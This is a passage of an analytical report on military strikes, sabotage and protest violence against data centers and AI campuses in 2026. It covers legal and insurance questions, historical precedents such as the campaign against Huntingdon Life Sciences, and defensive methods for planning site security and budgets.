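A conservative estimate, reported by NBC News and cited by CEOBS, put the number of attacks on data centers at 27 by 17 October 2026. This counts attacks rather than sites, so a site struck twice, as in Bahrain, may appear twice. CEOBS presents the total alongside the 2026 wars in the Middle East and Ukraine but does not make clear whether it includes the strikes of 2022. Two later strikes listed in the table above, on the VKontakte and finance ministry data centers, bring the total to at least 29 by 25 October.

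The total is a poor measure of harm. An attack that damages a building's outer wall counts the same as one that closes a campus for months. The total also leaves out some of the effects on people nearby. CEOBS points out that many data centers are in populated areas and that the pollution from a burning one is poorly understood.

### Why states strike data centers

The attackers have given or implied three main reasons: military use, economic pressure and retaliation. Iran justified its July strike on Bahrain by saying that Amazon provides cloud services for US military intelligence. Russia similarly claimed that Ukrainian military intelligence used a site it struck in September (Morales, 2026, *Russia bombs Ukrainian data centers in latest escalation*). Sputnik's *Russia Just Struck the Eyes of NATO's War Machine in Ukraine* (2026) quotes a military expert who made a similar claim about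 the De Novo data center in Kyiv. Sputnik is Russian state media, so its article is evidence of how Russia justifies the strike, not of how the building was used.

Much of Iran's campaign in the Gulf was meant to apply economic pressure. Iran could not match the military power of the United States and Israel, so it attacked refineries, tourist sites and data centers to raise the cost of the war for their partners. A drone costs very little compared with the chips in a data center. The damage is also visible, since millions of people notice when a payment app stops working.

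Kyiv said it struck Yandex in response to Russian attacks on Ukrainian data centers. Some observers also see an attempt to hold back Russian AI, and KSL's *Ukrainian drones hit Russia's top data center in attack on AI ambitions* describes the October strikes that way. That motive fits targets like the Yandex supercomputers and Sberbank's AI center better than it fits a social network or a tax database. The strikes as a whole look more like pressure on Russia's digital economy, of which AI is one part.

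The historian Phillips P. OBrien argues in *Targeting Data Centers As An Effective Tool Of War* (2026) that states will now treat data centers as effective and legitimate strategic targets, and will attack them both in wars and in conflicts short of war. The disruption in Russia supports the view that the strikes were effective against civilian life, but there is much less evidence of a military effect. President Volodymyr Zelensky said that the strikes had reduced the number of Russian bots on social media, but others soon disputed this. OBrien also treats Russian claims that the damage was minor as a sign that Moscow was worried, but this is weak evidence because Russian officials would presumably say the same if the damage really were minor.

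Some analysts hope that threats of retaliation could prevent such attacks. CSIS proposed that the United States announce it will view an attack on the assets of critical American companies as an attack on the country itself. The Gulf case gives limited grounds for confidence, because Iran struck Bahrain again in July after the United States had bombed Iran and attacked one of its data centers. Such a warning may work better on a government that is not already at war and so has more to lose.

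### What the law of war says

No treaty on the law of war has a special rule for data centers. The general rules for attacks on buildings are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. Russia and Ukraine are parties to it. The United States, Israel and Iran are not, but the core rules also bind them as customary law. Before striking a data center, commanders have to apply three tests:

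1. **Military objective.** The site must make an effective contribution to military action through its nature, location, purpose or use, and damaging it must offer a definite military advantage at the time. A site that fails either part is civilian, and attacking it is illegal.
2. **Proportionality.** The expected harm to civilians and civilian property must not be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage.
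3. **Precautions.** The attacker must take all feasible steps to check what the target is and to reduce harm to civilians, for example by choosing a different time or weapon.

The law has no intermediate category for a data center that serves both civilians and armed forces. If its military use is important enough to pass the first test, the building can become a lawful target even if most of its customers are civilians. Those customers then matter under the second and third tests. Technicians and cleaners remain civilians when they work in a lawful target, so an attacker has to count the expected deaths among them.

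The first test applies to each building. Amazon shares a US military cloud contract worth up to $9 billion with Google, Microsoft and Oracle, but the contract does not show that Amazon's site in Bahrain did military work. Goldman's claim that Iran can legitimately call data centers military targets is therefore too broad as a general statement. The data center linked to Bank Sepah did have a known military use, paying soldiers, but lawyers could disagree about whether payroll contributes directly enough to military action. The United States accepts some economic targets that sustain a war effort, while many other states and the International Committee of the Red Cross do not.

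Additional Protocol I forbids reprisals against civilian property, so Russia's attacks on Ukrainian data centers did not by themselves entitle Ukraine to hit Yandex. Each Yandex site would have needed a military use of its own to be a lawful target, as would each site that Russia struck. Weakening an economy or making a population tired of war does not count as a definite military advantage.

Under the proportionality test, a commander must count deaths, injuries and physical destruction. Lawyers have not settled whether the commander must also count the loss of data and services, such as erased records, frozen bank accounts or a failed glucose monitoring service. This question matters more for data centers than for most targets, because a strike may injure nobody on the site and still harm people hundreds of miles away.

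Even clear rules would only partly protect operators. CSIS doubts that Iran or Russia would respect them, and an attacker who tried to follow them may not know what is inside a building. "They don't carry a sticker that says, 'Military data here!'" Andrew Reddie of the University of California, Berkeley, told Goldman. Cloud companies could reduce the uncertainty by keeping military work in separate buildings, away from towns and ordinary customers. But this would make the military buildings easier to identify, which is one reason a government might refuse.

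### The attempted arson in Vilnius

States can also pay people to carry out attacks, which costs little and lets a government deny involvement. The best-known recent case near a data center took place in Vilnius, Lithuania, on 18 October 2026. Most of the evidence suggests that the target was something other than a data center, although some reports described the case as an attempt to burn one down.

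Between 2:00 and 2:30 a.m., a fire broke out on the fenced premises of a Lithuanian company. A security guard reacted quickly, and staff put the fire out before firefighters arrived. Daily Baltic's *Police identify two suspects in attempted Starlink arson in Vilnius* (2026) adds that the company had received a warning of possible threats. It lost no important equipment and kept operating without interruption. The warning and the guard appear to have helped limit the damage, although they did not stop the attackers from starting a fire.

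Police have identified two suspects, both in their twenties and living in Germany, where they are in custody. One has Turkish and German citizenship and the other Serbian and German. They had no known connection to Lithuania, arrived the day before the fire and left soon afterwards. On 27 October Lithuanian authorities formally named them as suspects in terrorism offenses, according to Daily Baltic's *Two men suspected of terrorism over Starlink arson attempts* (2026). Investigators also suspect them of trying to set fire to Starlink equipment in Bulgaria and of belonging to a group linked to a similar incident in Poland, but no court has yet ruled on any of the allegations.

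Police speak only of possible links between the fire and Russia, and Prime Minister Mindaugas Sinkevičius called it potentially connected to Russian hybrid warfare, meaning hostile acts that stop short of open war. InternetUA's *Литва підозрює двох іноземців у спробі підпалу компанії, яка зберігає обладнання Starlink* (2026) reports a more definite statement from Vilmantas Vitkauskas, the head of Lithuania's crisis center, who said that Lithuania regarded the fire as Russia-linked sabotage intended to weaken Ukraine's military capacity. The suspects' short visit and lack of local ties fit a paid job, but they do not show who paid. Public evidence of that would have to come from payments, messages or testimony.

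The target was almost certainly equipment for Starlink, the satellite internet service run by the American company SpaceX. Lithuania's Prosecutor General's Office calls it a Starlink base station, according to TVP World's *Lithuania charges two suspects with terrorism over Starlink arson attack* (2026). Sinkevičius said the company provided connections through nine satellite antennas used by Ukraine. Daily Baltic's *Police investigate attempted arson of Starlink equipment in Vilnius* (2026) reports that SpaceX rents premises there and that the equipment also serves residents and businesses. Vitkauskas thought a successful fire would probably have caused some disruption, though other stations could have limited it.

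The Vilnius case does not support CEOBS's conclusion that data centers are now targets of hybrid warfare, because CEOBS thinks Starlink was the more likely target. The case does show that a tenant's equipment can lead to an attack on a shared site, so a landlord needs to know which tenants an enemy government might want to harm.

### Investment and insurance

Before the war, the Gulf states hoped to become the third center for AI, after the United States and China. They promised over $2 trillion in AI investments with the United States, and in return they had to give up comparable Chinese technology. Helima Croft of RBC Capital Markets told Goldman that the attacks undermine confidence in the region as a place for such investment.

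The most prominent project is Stargate UAE, whose partners include OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia and Cisco. The original plan was for a campus of ten square miles (26 square kilometers). Iran has threatened the site by name, and the Council on Foreign Relations reports that the project is apparently under review. The UAE is also considering underground data centers, and Russia has begun to discuss how to hide or bury its own.

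None of this shows that investors are leaving the Gulf. The region's governments still have plenty of money and remain committed to AI, and Amazon has promised to replace its damaged equipment. But customers may now want assurances that such outages will not happen again, and the Council on Foreign Relations argues that Amazon, Microsoft, Oracle and Google cannot reasonably make that promise. In mid-October Iran's security chief warned that data centers and the undersea cables connected to them would be targets if the fighting resumed. Even if it does not, companies deciding where to build for the next twenty years have to consider the chance of another war.

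Insurance has become more expensive and sometimes hard to get. Joe Macejak of the insurance broker Marsh told Goldman that some insurers are uncomfortable with certain risks and that some clients are reconsidering whether to build. Ordinary property policies usually exclude war, so owners have to buy separate cover for it. Macejak warned that even insured companies cannot transfer all of the risk.

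Customers may also have to bear part of the loss. On 11 October Yandex changed its user agreement to classify drone and missile attacks as force majeure (events that release a company from its obligations) and disclaimed liability for the consequences. A business that rents servers should therefore check its contract's terms on war and whether its insurance covers an attack on a building it does not own.

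CSIS suggests that the US government could act as a backup insurer where private policies leave a gap. This would help companies rebuild and reassure their lenders. It could also encourage companies to build in dangerous places, because taxpayers would cover part of the loss. The government could reduce that risk by charging more in riskier countries or insuring only sites that meet its security requirements.

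## What earlier campaigns against laboratories and technology teach

Nobody can yet say how violence against AI will develop, but some earlier campaigns against science and technology have ended. The best documented is the campaign by British animal rights extremists against medical research. Understanding Animal Research's *The early history of animal rights extremism* dates its start to an arson attack on a drug company's laboratory in 1973. Loosely connected activists who shared the name Animal Liberation Front (ALF) went on to start hundreds of fires. Extremists later targeted the small companies that supplied laboratories, as well as employees and their families, because these targets were less able or less willing to defend themselves.

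### Huntingdon Life Sciences

Huntingdon Life Sciences, a company in Cambridgeshire, tested drugs and chemicals on animals for other companies, which needed the results to satisfy regulators. In 1997 allegations about its treatment of animals led customers to cancel orders, and new investors rescued it a year later. Activists founded Stop Huntingdon Animal Cruelty (SHAC) in November 1999 and promised to close the company within three years. The annual report (*Form 10-K*) for 2008 of Huntingdon's parent company, Life Sciences Research, describes how the campaign's targets soon included staff, shareholders, customers, banks and suppliers.

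In the campaign against the animal-testing company Huntingdon Life Sciences, staff suffered the worst violence. Arsonists burned employees' cars outside their homes at night, and attackers assaulted two senior managers as they returned from work. In March 2000 Stop Huntingdon Animal Cruelty (SHAC) wrote to the company's 1,700 private investors in Britain and threatened to picket them. Hundreds sold their shares immediately, according to IR Impact's *That sinking feeling* (2001). A 70-year-old who kept his shares found protesters holding pictures of beagle puppies outside his home.

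The campaign then nearly cut the company off from the financial system. Royal Bank of Scotland had lent it £22.6 million and was extending the loan only weeks at a time until January 2001, when the Stephens Group, an American investor, took over the debt. By July no commercial bank in Britain would handle Huntingdon's payments, because extremists had intimidated bank staff. The Department of Trade and Industry let the company use one of the department's accounts at the Bank of England. *Bank of England agrees to bail out animal testing company* (Morris, 2014) reports that more than £100 million a year was expected to pass through the account.

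Huntingdon's insurance broker, Marsh, also pulled out after protests at its offices, and in December 2002 the department began to insure Huntingdon from its own resources. Liability Risk and Insurance's *Huntingdon bail-out* notes that the government had never before insured a commercial company, except against terrorism. Huntingdon's auditor, Deloitte, left two months later. Accountancy Age's *Huntingdon seeks audit rescue* (2003) describes a two-week campaign in which activists targeted directors at home, smashed office windows and blocked phone and email lines.

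Moving the parent company to the United States in 2002 gave shareholders more privacy, but the campaign continued there. Pincock's *Animal extremists get company delisted?* reports that in September 2005 the New York Stock Exchange called off the company's listing minutes before trading was due to start, with the chief executive already in the building. The shares began trading on a sister exchange 15 months later.

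The campaign probably did less financial damage to Huntingdon than BreakingNews.ie claimed. The site blamed activists for most of the fall in the company's shares, from over 110p in 1997 to 1.75p in early 2001, when the whole company was worth £5.1 million. But Life Sciences Research reported that the shares never rose above 28p in the first quarter of 2000, so about three quarters of the fall had happened by the time the campaign was a few months old. The 1997 scandal and the rescue, which more than doubled the number of shares, better explain that part.

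Huntingdon's revenue grew during the campaign, from $94 million in 1999 to $158 million in 2004 and $242 million in 2008. SHAC made it hard for the company to borrow, buy insurance and trade its shares, but never took away enough customers to close the laboratories. A bank or an auditor could end the harassment by giving up one small client, while drug companies still had to test their products somewhere. Huntingdon was still in business when SHAC ended its campaign in August 2014. SHAC blamed an "onslaught of government repression," according to The Independent's *Animal rights group ends 15-year campaign against experiments at Huntingdon*.

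### The Oxford laboratory

Other groups copied SHAC's pressure on suppliers. In January 2004 the University of Cambridge abandoned plans for a primate research laboratory, partly because protecting it from protesters was becoming more expensive, as BioEd Online reported. The group that had opposed it renamed itself SPEAK and then campaigned against an £18 million laboratory under construction in Oxford.

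SPEAK publicly rejected violence, but other activists attacked or threatened the builders. Vandals damaged the offices of a concrete supplier. Shareholders of Montpellier, which owned the main contractor, received forged letters in its chairman's name urging them to sell. The shares fell to their lowest price in four years, according to The Independent's *Animal rights activists halt building of laboratory*. In July 2004, Montpellier and the university agreed to end the contract.

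Oxford University took 16 months to restart building work on its animal laboratory. In November 2004 it obtained an injunction that kept named people and groups at least 50 yards from the site, except during a weekly demonstration. Building magazine's *University determined to press on with the project despite campaign by activists* reported that the university did not expect to name its new contractor, and that the contractor would not advertise its presence on the site. The magazine later heard that a firm had agreed to do the work in return for a higher price and a promise of future work. The government took over the cost of security, according to the BBC's *See inside the Oxford animal lab*.

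Construction of the Oxford laboratory resumed on 30 November 2005. Students and academics founded a group called Pro-Test in 2006 to defend the laboratory in public, while extremists planted incendiary devices in Oxford colleges. A court later sentenced one of SPEAK's founders to ten years in prison for conspiracy to commit arson. The building opened in November 2008, about three years later than the university had first expected. The Scientist reported that barbed wire and cameras still surrounded it.

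Cambridge and Oxford faced the same animal rights movement within months of each other, but only Oxford finished its laboratory. Government money and a court injunction against protesters probably account for much of the difference. However, some of Cambridge's own staff also had doubts about its project, which makes the two cases harder to compare.

### What the authorities did

For years the British government did little to help the small firms that animal rights extremists targeted. Mills (2012) argues in *Assessing the challenge of policing animal rights extremism in the UK* that ministers acted only in 2004, when Japanese drug companies threatened to leave Britain after protesters had gone to their employees' homes. Mills had served in one of the national police units that dealt with the problem.

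Police first had to recognize that the attacks were connected. Local officers often recorded a damaged car as ordinary vandalism because they hadn't asked the owner where they worked. A new unit, the National Extremism Tactical Coordination Unit, gathered reports from every police force and advised companies. A minister told Parliament that police arrested animal rights activists 117 times in the first four months of 2004, compared with 15 times in the same months of 2003 (Hansard, 2004).

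Five police forces also spent about £4 million on a joint investigation of SHAC. On 1 May 2007 more than 700 officers searched 34 addresses in Britain, the Netherlands and Belgium and arrested 32 people. Investigators recovered deleted files showing that the leaders of the public campaign had reviewed lists of attacks and passed on victims' addresses. The leaders had also published anonymous claims of responsibility in the ALF's name. In January 2009 a judge sentenced seven people to a total of 50 years in prison.

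Companies also used the civil courts. In April 2003 Huntingdon won an injunction under the Protection from Harassment Act that barred protesters from going within 50 yards of employees' homes. By early 2009 about two dozen other organizations had won similar orders.

Parliament added new offenses in the Serious Organised Crime and Police Act of 2005. Section 145 punishes people who interfere with contracts in order to harm an animal research organization, for example by threatening a crime unless a supplier stops trading with it. Section 146 covers intimidation of people connected with such an organization. *Combating animal rights extremism in the UK*, from the London defense think tank RUSI, reports the first conviction under section 145, in August 2006.

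The government set limits on its banking and insurance support. The trade secretary, Patricia Hewitt, promised that her department would not give Huntingdon an overdraft or become a "supplier of last resort" for other companies in difficulty (Hansard 2001). Huntingdon repaid the full cost of both services, although Hansard (2003) records that the department might still have had to pay insurance claims.

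In the United States, federal prosecutors charged SHAC's American branch and seven activists in 2004. A court convicted the branch and six of the activists in March 2006, imposed prison terms of up to six years and ordered them to pay Huntingdon $1 million. Congress then passed the Animal Enterprise Terrorism Act, which became law in November 2006. It extended an existing law to threats against businesses and people connected with an animal enterprise, such as a laboratory's bank. Huntingdon's parent company credited the act with a decline in crime, but it gave no figures, and the six had already gone to prison under the older law.

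### Why the attacks declined

The table combines yearly counts from the British drug industry's trade association with figures from RUSI's *Containing animal rights extremism*, Outsourcing-Pharma's *New law halves UK animal extremist attacks* (2006), The Pharma Letter's *Sharp drop in UK animal extremist attacks* (2007) and The Independent.

| Incidents in Britain | 2003 | 2004 | 2005 | 2006 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
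| Protests at private homes | 259 | 179 | 57 | 20 |
| Damage to property | no figure | 177 | 85 | 50 |
| Threatening or abusive messages | no figure | 108 | 36 | 6 |
| Companies and organizations that gave in | no figure | 113 | 103 | 39 |

In 2005 property damage halved and threatening messages fell by two thirds, yet almost as many companies gave in as the year before. Companies seem to have stayed afraid for about a year after the attacks declined. Suppliers could see what had happened to others but could not tell that the danger was falling.

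Incident counts also depend on what each source includes. Police recorded more than 145 incidents at homes in 2006, while the industry counted 20, probably because it included only large, disorderly gatherings. The police figure had dropped below five by 2010. Police also recorded 87 crimes linked to animal research in the last quarter of 2006 and ten in the first quarter of 2010.

Arrests explain much of this fall, but the 2007 raids and the first conviction under section 145 came too late to explain its first and steepest part. The injunctions of 2003 and the wave of ordinary arrests in 2004 fit the timing better. The raids may have kept the campaign from recovering by removing the people who chose its targets and organized it. Some of the activity moved abroad, a form of target substitution. Police saw British extremists in Austria, France, Ireland and Spain, and French police noticed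 an increase after the 2007 arrests.

A second explanation is that extremists lost public support. In 2004 people campaigning against a guinea pig farm stole the body of Gladys Hammond, a relative of the owners, from her grave. The press had already become more hostile to extremists, and the theft disgusted many people who disliked animal experiments. *The Challenging Road towards a Unified Animal Research Network in Europe* attributes the decline across Europe to both better policing and a collapse in public support for extremism. The two probably worked together, since public anger made tougher laws easier to pass and may have discouraged donors.

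The public's loss of sympathy for the attackers did not increase its support for animal research. Times Higher Education's *Why animal researchers are ending their silence* describes a poll in which support for using animals in medical research had dropped from 76 to 66 percent. The drop worried the government enough to start talks on openness, and about 40 organizations signed a pledge in October 2012. This led to the 2014 Concordat on Openness on Animal Research, whose signatories promise to be clear about when and why they use animals, communicate better, look for ways to inform the public and report on their progress. By 2025, 132 institutions had signed, and they offer resources such as virtual tours and statistics on the animals they use.

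The Concordat cannot have caused the decline in violence, which was almost complete by 2010. *Open Transparent Communication about Animals in Laboratories* suggests the reverse, that the 2005 law may have made researchers feel safe enough to speak. Huntingdon, a partial exception, invited journalists, schools and local groups into its laboratories at the height of the campaign, and said that press coverage improved as a result. No one has separated the effect of those visits from that of the arrests. Openness may still help to keep violence low, but the British record offers little proof that it does.

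### The civil liberties objections

Mills thinks the policing worked but did too much harm to lawful protest. The label "domestic extremism" covered both arsonists and people who stood outside a laboratory with placards, and police used stop-and-search powers and undercover officers against groups that included many lawful protesters. He argues that some people stopped protesting because they feared arrest.

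There is limited evidence that fear reduced lawful protest. Demonstrations about animal research fell from 530 in 2009 to 328 in 2010, and only 2 percent of those in 2010 involved any crime, so the drop in lawful protest was large. Fear is one possible reason, but the people who used to organize demonstrations were also in prison, and some supporters may have moved to other causes. In 2006, when violence had already fallen steeply, the drug industry found no decline in attendance at peaceful demonstrations.

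Another objection is that section 145 protects only one industry. It covers threats against a builder meant to stop an animal laboratory, but not threats meant to stop a road or power plant. The government answered that no other industry faced such a campaign against its suppliers. That is reasonable, but the need for a new offense is less clear than it looks, because the court convicted SHAC's leaders of conspiracy to blackmail, which was already an offense.

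American critics of the Animal Enterprise Terrorism Act of 2006 object most to its use of the word "terrorism" for offenses that can consist of property damage alone. The act exempts peaceful picketing and other protected speech, but five activists argued in Blum v. Holder that its wording still deterred them from lawful protest. A federal appeals court ruled against them in 2014 because they had not shown a real risk of prosecution, so it never decided whether the law was too broad.

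### Nuclear plants, phone masts and early computers

The anti-nuclear movements of the 1970s were far larger than the animal rights campaign and mostly peaceful. In *Campaigns, Skirmishes and Battles* (1990), the sociologist Dieter Rucht compared the movements in the United States, France and West Germany. He explained their different tactics partly by how open each political system was to opponents and how the authorities reacted to protest. People have a reason to stay within the law when they can stop or change a project through hearings and courts. If the state presses ahead and relies on force, moderates may drop out, leaving only protesters who are ready to fight.

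In February 1975, West German police removed protesters from the site of a planned reactor at Wyhl, and many thousands returned within days. The state government then negotiated, the occupation ended peacefully, and the plant was never built. In July 1977, French police used grenades against a mass demonstration at the Creys-Malville reactor site and killed a teacher, Vital Michalon. Large protests there faded, but a small group attacked the unfinished reactor in 1982.

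Violence may have helped stop Spain's Lemóniz nuclear plant. The Basque separatist group ETA killed five people connected with the project between 1978 and 1982, including two senior engineers, and the plant never opened. The project also faced mass opposition and doubts about its cost, so the killings alone do not explain the outcome.

In Britain in 2020, a false theory that 5G phone signals caused or spread COVID-19 led to a sudden wave of arson. By early May, attackers had set fire to nearly 80 phone masts, many of which did not carry 5G. One served a temporary hospital in Birmingham. People also abused telecom engineers in the street, including some who worked on ordinary broadband. The wave faded within months as police made arrests, social media companies removed posts and lockdowns eased. No organization had called for the attacks, so police had no leaders to arrest. The masts were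 also cheap to repair compared with an AI campus.

Attacks on computing go back more than fifty years. In August 1970 four opponents of the Vietnam War bombed Sterling Hall at the University of Wisconsin because it housed a mathematics center funded by the US Army. The explosion killed Robert Fassnacht, a physicist who had nothing to do with the center, and injured three others. It wrecked much of the physics department and did less harm to the mathematics center. Fassnacht's death turned many students away from militant protest.

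The French group CLODO, whose name stood for a committee to "liquidate or divert" computers, attacked computer companies and a government computing center around Toulouse between 1980 and 1983. It saw computers as tools of surveillance and control. Nobody died in the attacks. The members said they worked with computers themselves, and police never publicly identified them. CLODO's targets and reasons were similar to those of today's European cells, but it did not slow the spread of computers or start a lasting movement.

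### How to use a precedent

An earlier campaign is a useful guide to a new threat only if the two are alike in the ways that shaped the outcome. Defenders can compare them on five points: the grievance, the attackers, the targets, public support and the cost of stopping. An attack by unknown people, such as the one on California's Metcalf substation in 2013, offers little to compare on the first two. Set against the animal rights campaign, the attacks on AI look like this:

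| Point | Animal research in Britain | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Grievance | One cause and a clear demand | Many causes, from war to electricity to fear of extinction |
| Attackers | Known leaders with a website and public fundraising | Separate cells, lone individuals and, in wartime, states |
| Targets | Small companies and their suppliers | Very large companies, their contractors, local officials and the public grid |
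| Public support | Most people accepted the research, and attacks lost the extremists sympathy | Widespread lawful opposition, with little known about support for violence |
| Cost of stopping | Low for a supplier, ruinous for Huntingdon | Low for a contractor or councillor, enormous for a leading AI company |

The differences between the attackers matter most for police. The SHAC investigation succeeded because a few people chose the targets and kept records. Arresting one German cell would not stop another that has never met it. The 5G fires are a better model for a wave of imitators. These precedents offer little guidance on missiles and drones.

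The range of grievances makes a settlement harder, since no single concession could satisfy people who variously object to the war in Gaza, gas turbines and the risk of human extinction. It may also weaken the attackers, who cannot easily agree on a target or keep up pressure on one company for years. Operators can address practical complaints, such as noise or water use near a site, before any violence occurs.

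Threats from protesters might well make a local builder or small equipment supplier drop a data center project, as Montpellier dropped the Oxford laboratory, though picketing a bank's branch will not make it drop Amazon or Microsoft. Companies should therefore plan early to support contractors who receive threats, including by helping with security and offering to keep their names out of publicity. Governments could also provide insurance, as Britain did for Huntingdon. That insurance worked, with strict limits and repayment of costs, but it covered one small company against criminals. A government that insured AI campuses against war could face a single claim of tens of billions of dollars.

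Intimidation is most likely to succeed against people who lose least by giving in. A leading AI company that stopped its work would give up an enormous investment, and its competitors would carry on. A councillor can end the danger to their family by changing one vote or resigning, which would do little harm to the AI industry but may deny the town a fair decision.

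## Deciding what to protect against and how much to spend

An operator can't protect a site against every attacker, from a lone arsonist to an air force, so it has to decide which attacks the site must withstand, which to leave to the government, and how much to spend on protection. Nuclear regulators have long had a method for dividing this work between operators and the government, and much of it also applies to data centers.

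### The design basis threat

A design basis threat is a written description of the attacker that a site must withstand. Engineers plan for floods the same way, by choosing the water level up to which a building must stay dry.

In the United States, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission writes the design basis threat for nuclear power plants. The public part describes well-trained attackers who are willing to kill or die and may have an insider's help. It also covers an insider acting alone and a cyberattack. The commission tells the plants, but not the public, how many attackers to plan for and what equipment they would have. At least once every three years it stages a mock attack on each plant, and the plant must correct any serious weakness found.

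This replaces the vague question of whether a site is secure with one that can be tested in an exercise, and nobody has to estimate how likely an attack is. The weakness is that somebody has to decide how strong an attacker to plan for, and those who pay for the guards would prefer a weak one. In 2006 GAO reported that the commission's staff had removed some weapons from a draft after the nuclear industry objected. GAO warned that this created an appearance of industry influence.

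No regulator writes a design basis threat for American data centers in general, so AI companies have to write their own. The table uses illustrative numbers to show a simple one for Alder Ridge, a fictional campus of eight buildings.

| Attacker | What the site assumes | What the defense must achieve |
|---|---|---|
| Lone individual | One person without military training or inside help, who has studied public maps and photographs | Guards or police stop the person before any building loses power or cooling |
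| Organized cell | Up to four people who have watched the site and come at night | At most one building stops, for no more than a week |
| Crowd | Up to 500 protesters, of whom 30 try to get in | Nobody enters a building, and guards injure nobody |
| Insider | One employee or contractor with access to one building | The person cannot stop a second building, and supervisors learn of any damage within an hour |
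| Paid agents of a foreign state | The same abilities as the cell | The same as for the cell |
| Armed forces | Missiles, military drones and aircraft | Stopping them is the government's job; staff can reach shelter, and vital work continues elsewhere |

The last column matters as much as the description of the attacker. Alder Ridge's owner accepts that a cell might stop one building for a week because it can manage without the building for that long. A real version would also set a date for the next review and list events that call for an earlier one, such as an attack on a similar site or the arrival of a tenant with military customers.

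### Where the operator's duty ends

Missile defense is the clearest case of protection to leave to the government, because only a government has the radar, interceptors and legal authority to shoot down a missile, and taxpayers already pay for these defenses. American nuclear plants have not had to protect themselves against attack by an enemy of the United States since 1967. The rule followed a dispute over a planned reactor in Florida, where an opponent wanted the design to account for a possible attack from Cuba. A federal appeals court upheld the rule in 1968.

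A hijacked airliner is a harder case because the attacker is not a state, yet no guard force could stop the plane. In 2007 the commission left such attacks out of the design basis threat, reasoning that airline security and the military had to stop them. But two years later it required designers of new reactors to assess what a large airliner's impact would do and reduce the effects. An AI company can likewise leave intercepting missiles to the government, but it still has to shelter its staff, keep copies of its data elsewhere and plan for losing the site.

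The old nuclear rule depends on who the attacker is, but a guard can't tell during an attack whether a foreign government is paying an arsonist. A campus should therefore decide which attacks to protect against based on what attackers can do, as Alder Ridge does.

The division of responsibility between companies and government is less certain for sites abroad. American Security Project's *Securing the Stack* (2026) points out that no legal framework defines what the US government owes to privately owned, American-linked AI sites in other countries, or who is liable if a conflict disrupts them. A company that builds abroad needs to know what air defense the host government will provide, and it should not count on the US government to make up for any shortfall.

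### Whether help arrives in time

Protection against attackers on the ground depends heavily on where the alarm sounds, because the time they still need after the alarm must be longer than the response time. Suppose police need 10 minutes to reach Alder Ridge, and intruders would need 15 minutes to get from the fence to the equipment and damage it.

| Stage | Minutes it takes | Minutes left if the alarm sounds as the stage begins |
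|---|---|---|
| Outer fence | 1 | 15 |
| Open ground | 2 | 14 |
| Outer door | 4 | 12 |
| Inner door | 5 | 8 |
| Reaching and damaging the equipment | 3 | 3 |

The police take 10 minutes to arrive. An alarm at the outer door gives them 12 minutes to stop the intruders, but an alarm at the inner door gives them only eight. Nuclear security planners use the term "critical detection point" for the last place where an alarm still leaves enough time. Sensors beyond it may help to catch the intruders, but the police will arrive too late to save the equipment.

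Checking an alarm also takes time. If a guard spends three minutes looking for the right camera before calling the police, only nine minutes remain after an alarm at the outer door, and help arrives a minute late. Quicker checking, or an alarm on the open ground, would solve the problem without a stronger door. Planners should also avoid relying on the average police response time, because the police will take longer on many nights. A response time they meet in nine drills out of ten is safer.

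The timing also gives a rough estimate of how often the defense works. If there is a 60 percent chance of detecting intruders early enough and a 50 percent chance that a strong enough response then arrives in time, the defense works 30 percent of the time (0.6 × 0.5). If those chances rise to 90 and 80 percent, it works about 70 percent of the time.

### What a measure is worth

Whether that improvement is worth buying depends on the loss it prevents. The standard formula is:

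**Yearly expected loss = attempts per year × (1 − chance the defense works) × cost of a success**

Suppose Alder Ridge faces an average of one attempt every 50 years, or 0.02 a year, and a successful attack costs the owner $400 million. If its defenses stop 30 percent of attempts, the expected loss is 0.02 × 0.7 × $400 million, or $5.6 million a year. If they stop 70 percent, the expected loss falls to 0.02 × 0.3 × $400 million, or $2.4 million a year. The improvement is worth up to $3.2 million a year.

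These are averages, and the actual loss will usually be zero but occasionally enormous. Protection lowers the chance of at least one successful attack over 20 years from about 25 percent to 11 percent. A company that could not survive losing $400 million might sensibly pay more than $3.2 million a year for that reduction. Deaths and injuries do not fit into a dollar total, so an operator can treat staff safety as a fixed requirement and use the formula only for property and service.

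The attempt rate is the most problematic input because it is usually a guess. The next table multiplies and divides it by ten and keeps everything else the same.

| Attempts per year | Loss at 30 percent | Loss at 70 percent | Most the improvement is worth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.002 (one in 500 years) | $0.56 million | $0.24 million | $0.32 million |
| 0.02 (one in 50 years) | $5.6 million | $2.4 million | $3.2 million |
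| 0.2 (one in 5 years) | $56 million | $24 million | $32 million |

If the improvement costs $2 million a year, it is a waste of money at the rate in the top row and a bargain at the rate in the bottom row, so a security manager who wants a larger budget or a finance director who wants a smaller one can choose a rate that supports their case.

It is more honest to calculate how often attempts would have to occur to justify the spending. At $2 million a year, the improvement pays for itself if attempts come more than once every 80 years on average ($2 million ÷ (0.4 × $400 million) = 0.0125 a year). People who disagree about the exact rate may still agree on whether it is above or below that figure.

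Each site needs to make this calculation for itself, because a national estimate is too broad to guide what one site should buy. The American Security Project estimates that American AI infrastructure needs $2 billion in extra spending on cyber and physical defenses by 2030. The country could afford that, since it is about 6 percent of what OpenAI's Abilene campus alone cost.

### What a record of no attacks can show

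Most sites have never had a serious attack, but statisticians can still put an upper bound on the rate by dividing 3 by the number of site-years observed. If 50 similar sites have gone three years without an attempt, the bound is 3 ÷ 150, or 0.02 a year. A rate above this bound would make the clean record surprising. If attempts happen at random at a rate *r*, the chance of none in *n* site-years is e^(−*rn*), which falls to 5 percent when *rn* is about 3.

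The result is an upper bound, and the real rate could be far lower. The estimate also assumes that somebody would have noticed and reported an attempt. The American Security Project says that intrusions at data centers rarely become known to the authorities or the public, because the United States has no general requirement to report them.

The bound may be much too low for the most prominent sites, because the calculation treats all 50 as equally likely targets and attackers choose famous names. Suppose one site is in the news every month and the other 49 are unknown outside the industry. The famous site contributes only three site-years of data, and on that evidence alone its rate could be as high as one attempt a year. Even at 0.3 attempts a year, 15 times the pooled bound, it would have about a 40 percent chance of seeing no attempts in three years.

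Old records also lose their value when the threat changes. Three quiet years in the Gulf before March 2026 would have given no warning of the strikes that followed. An operator should use the record for ordinary sites in ordinary times, but for a well-known campus it should also use what police and intelligence agencies know about current threats.

### Target substitution and the budget

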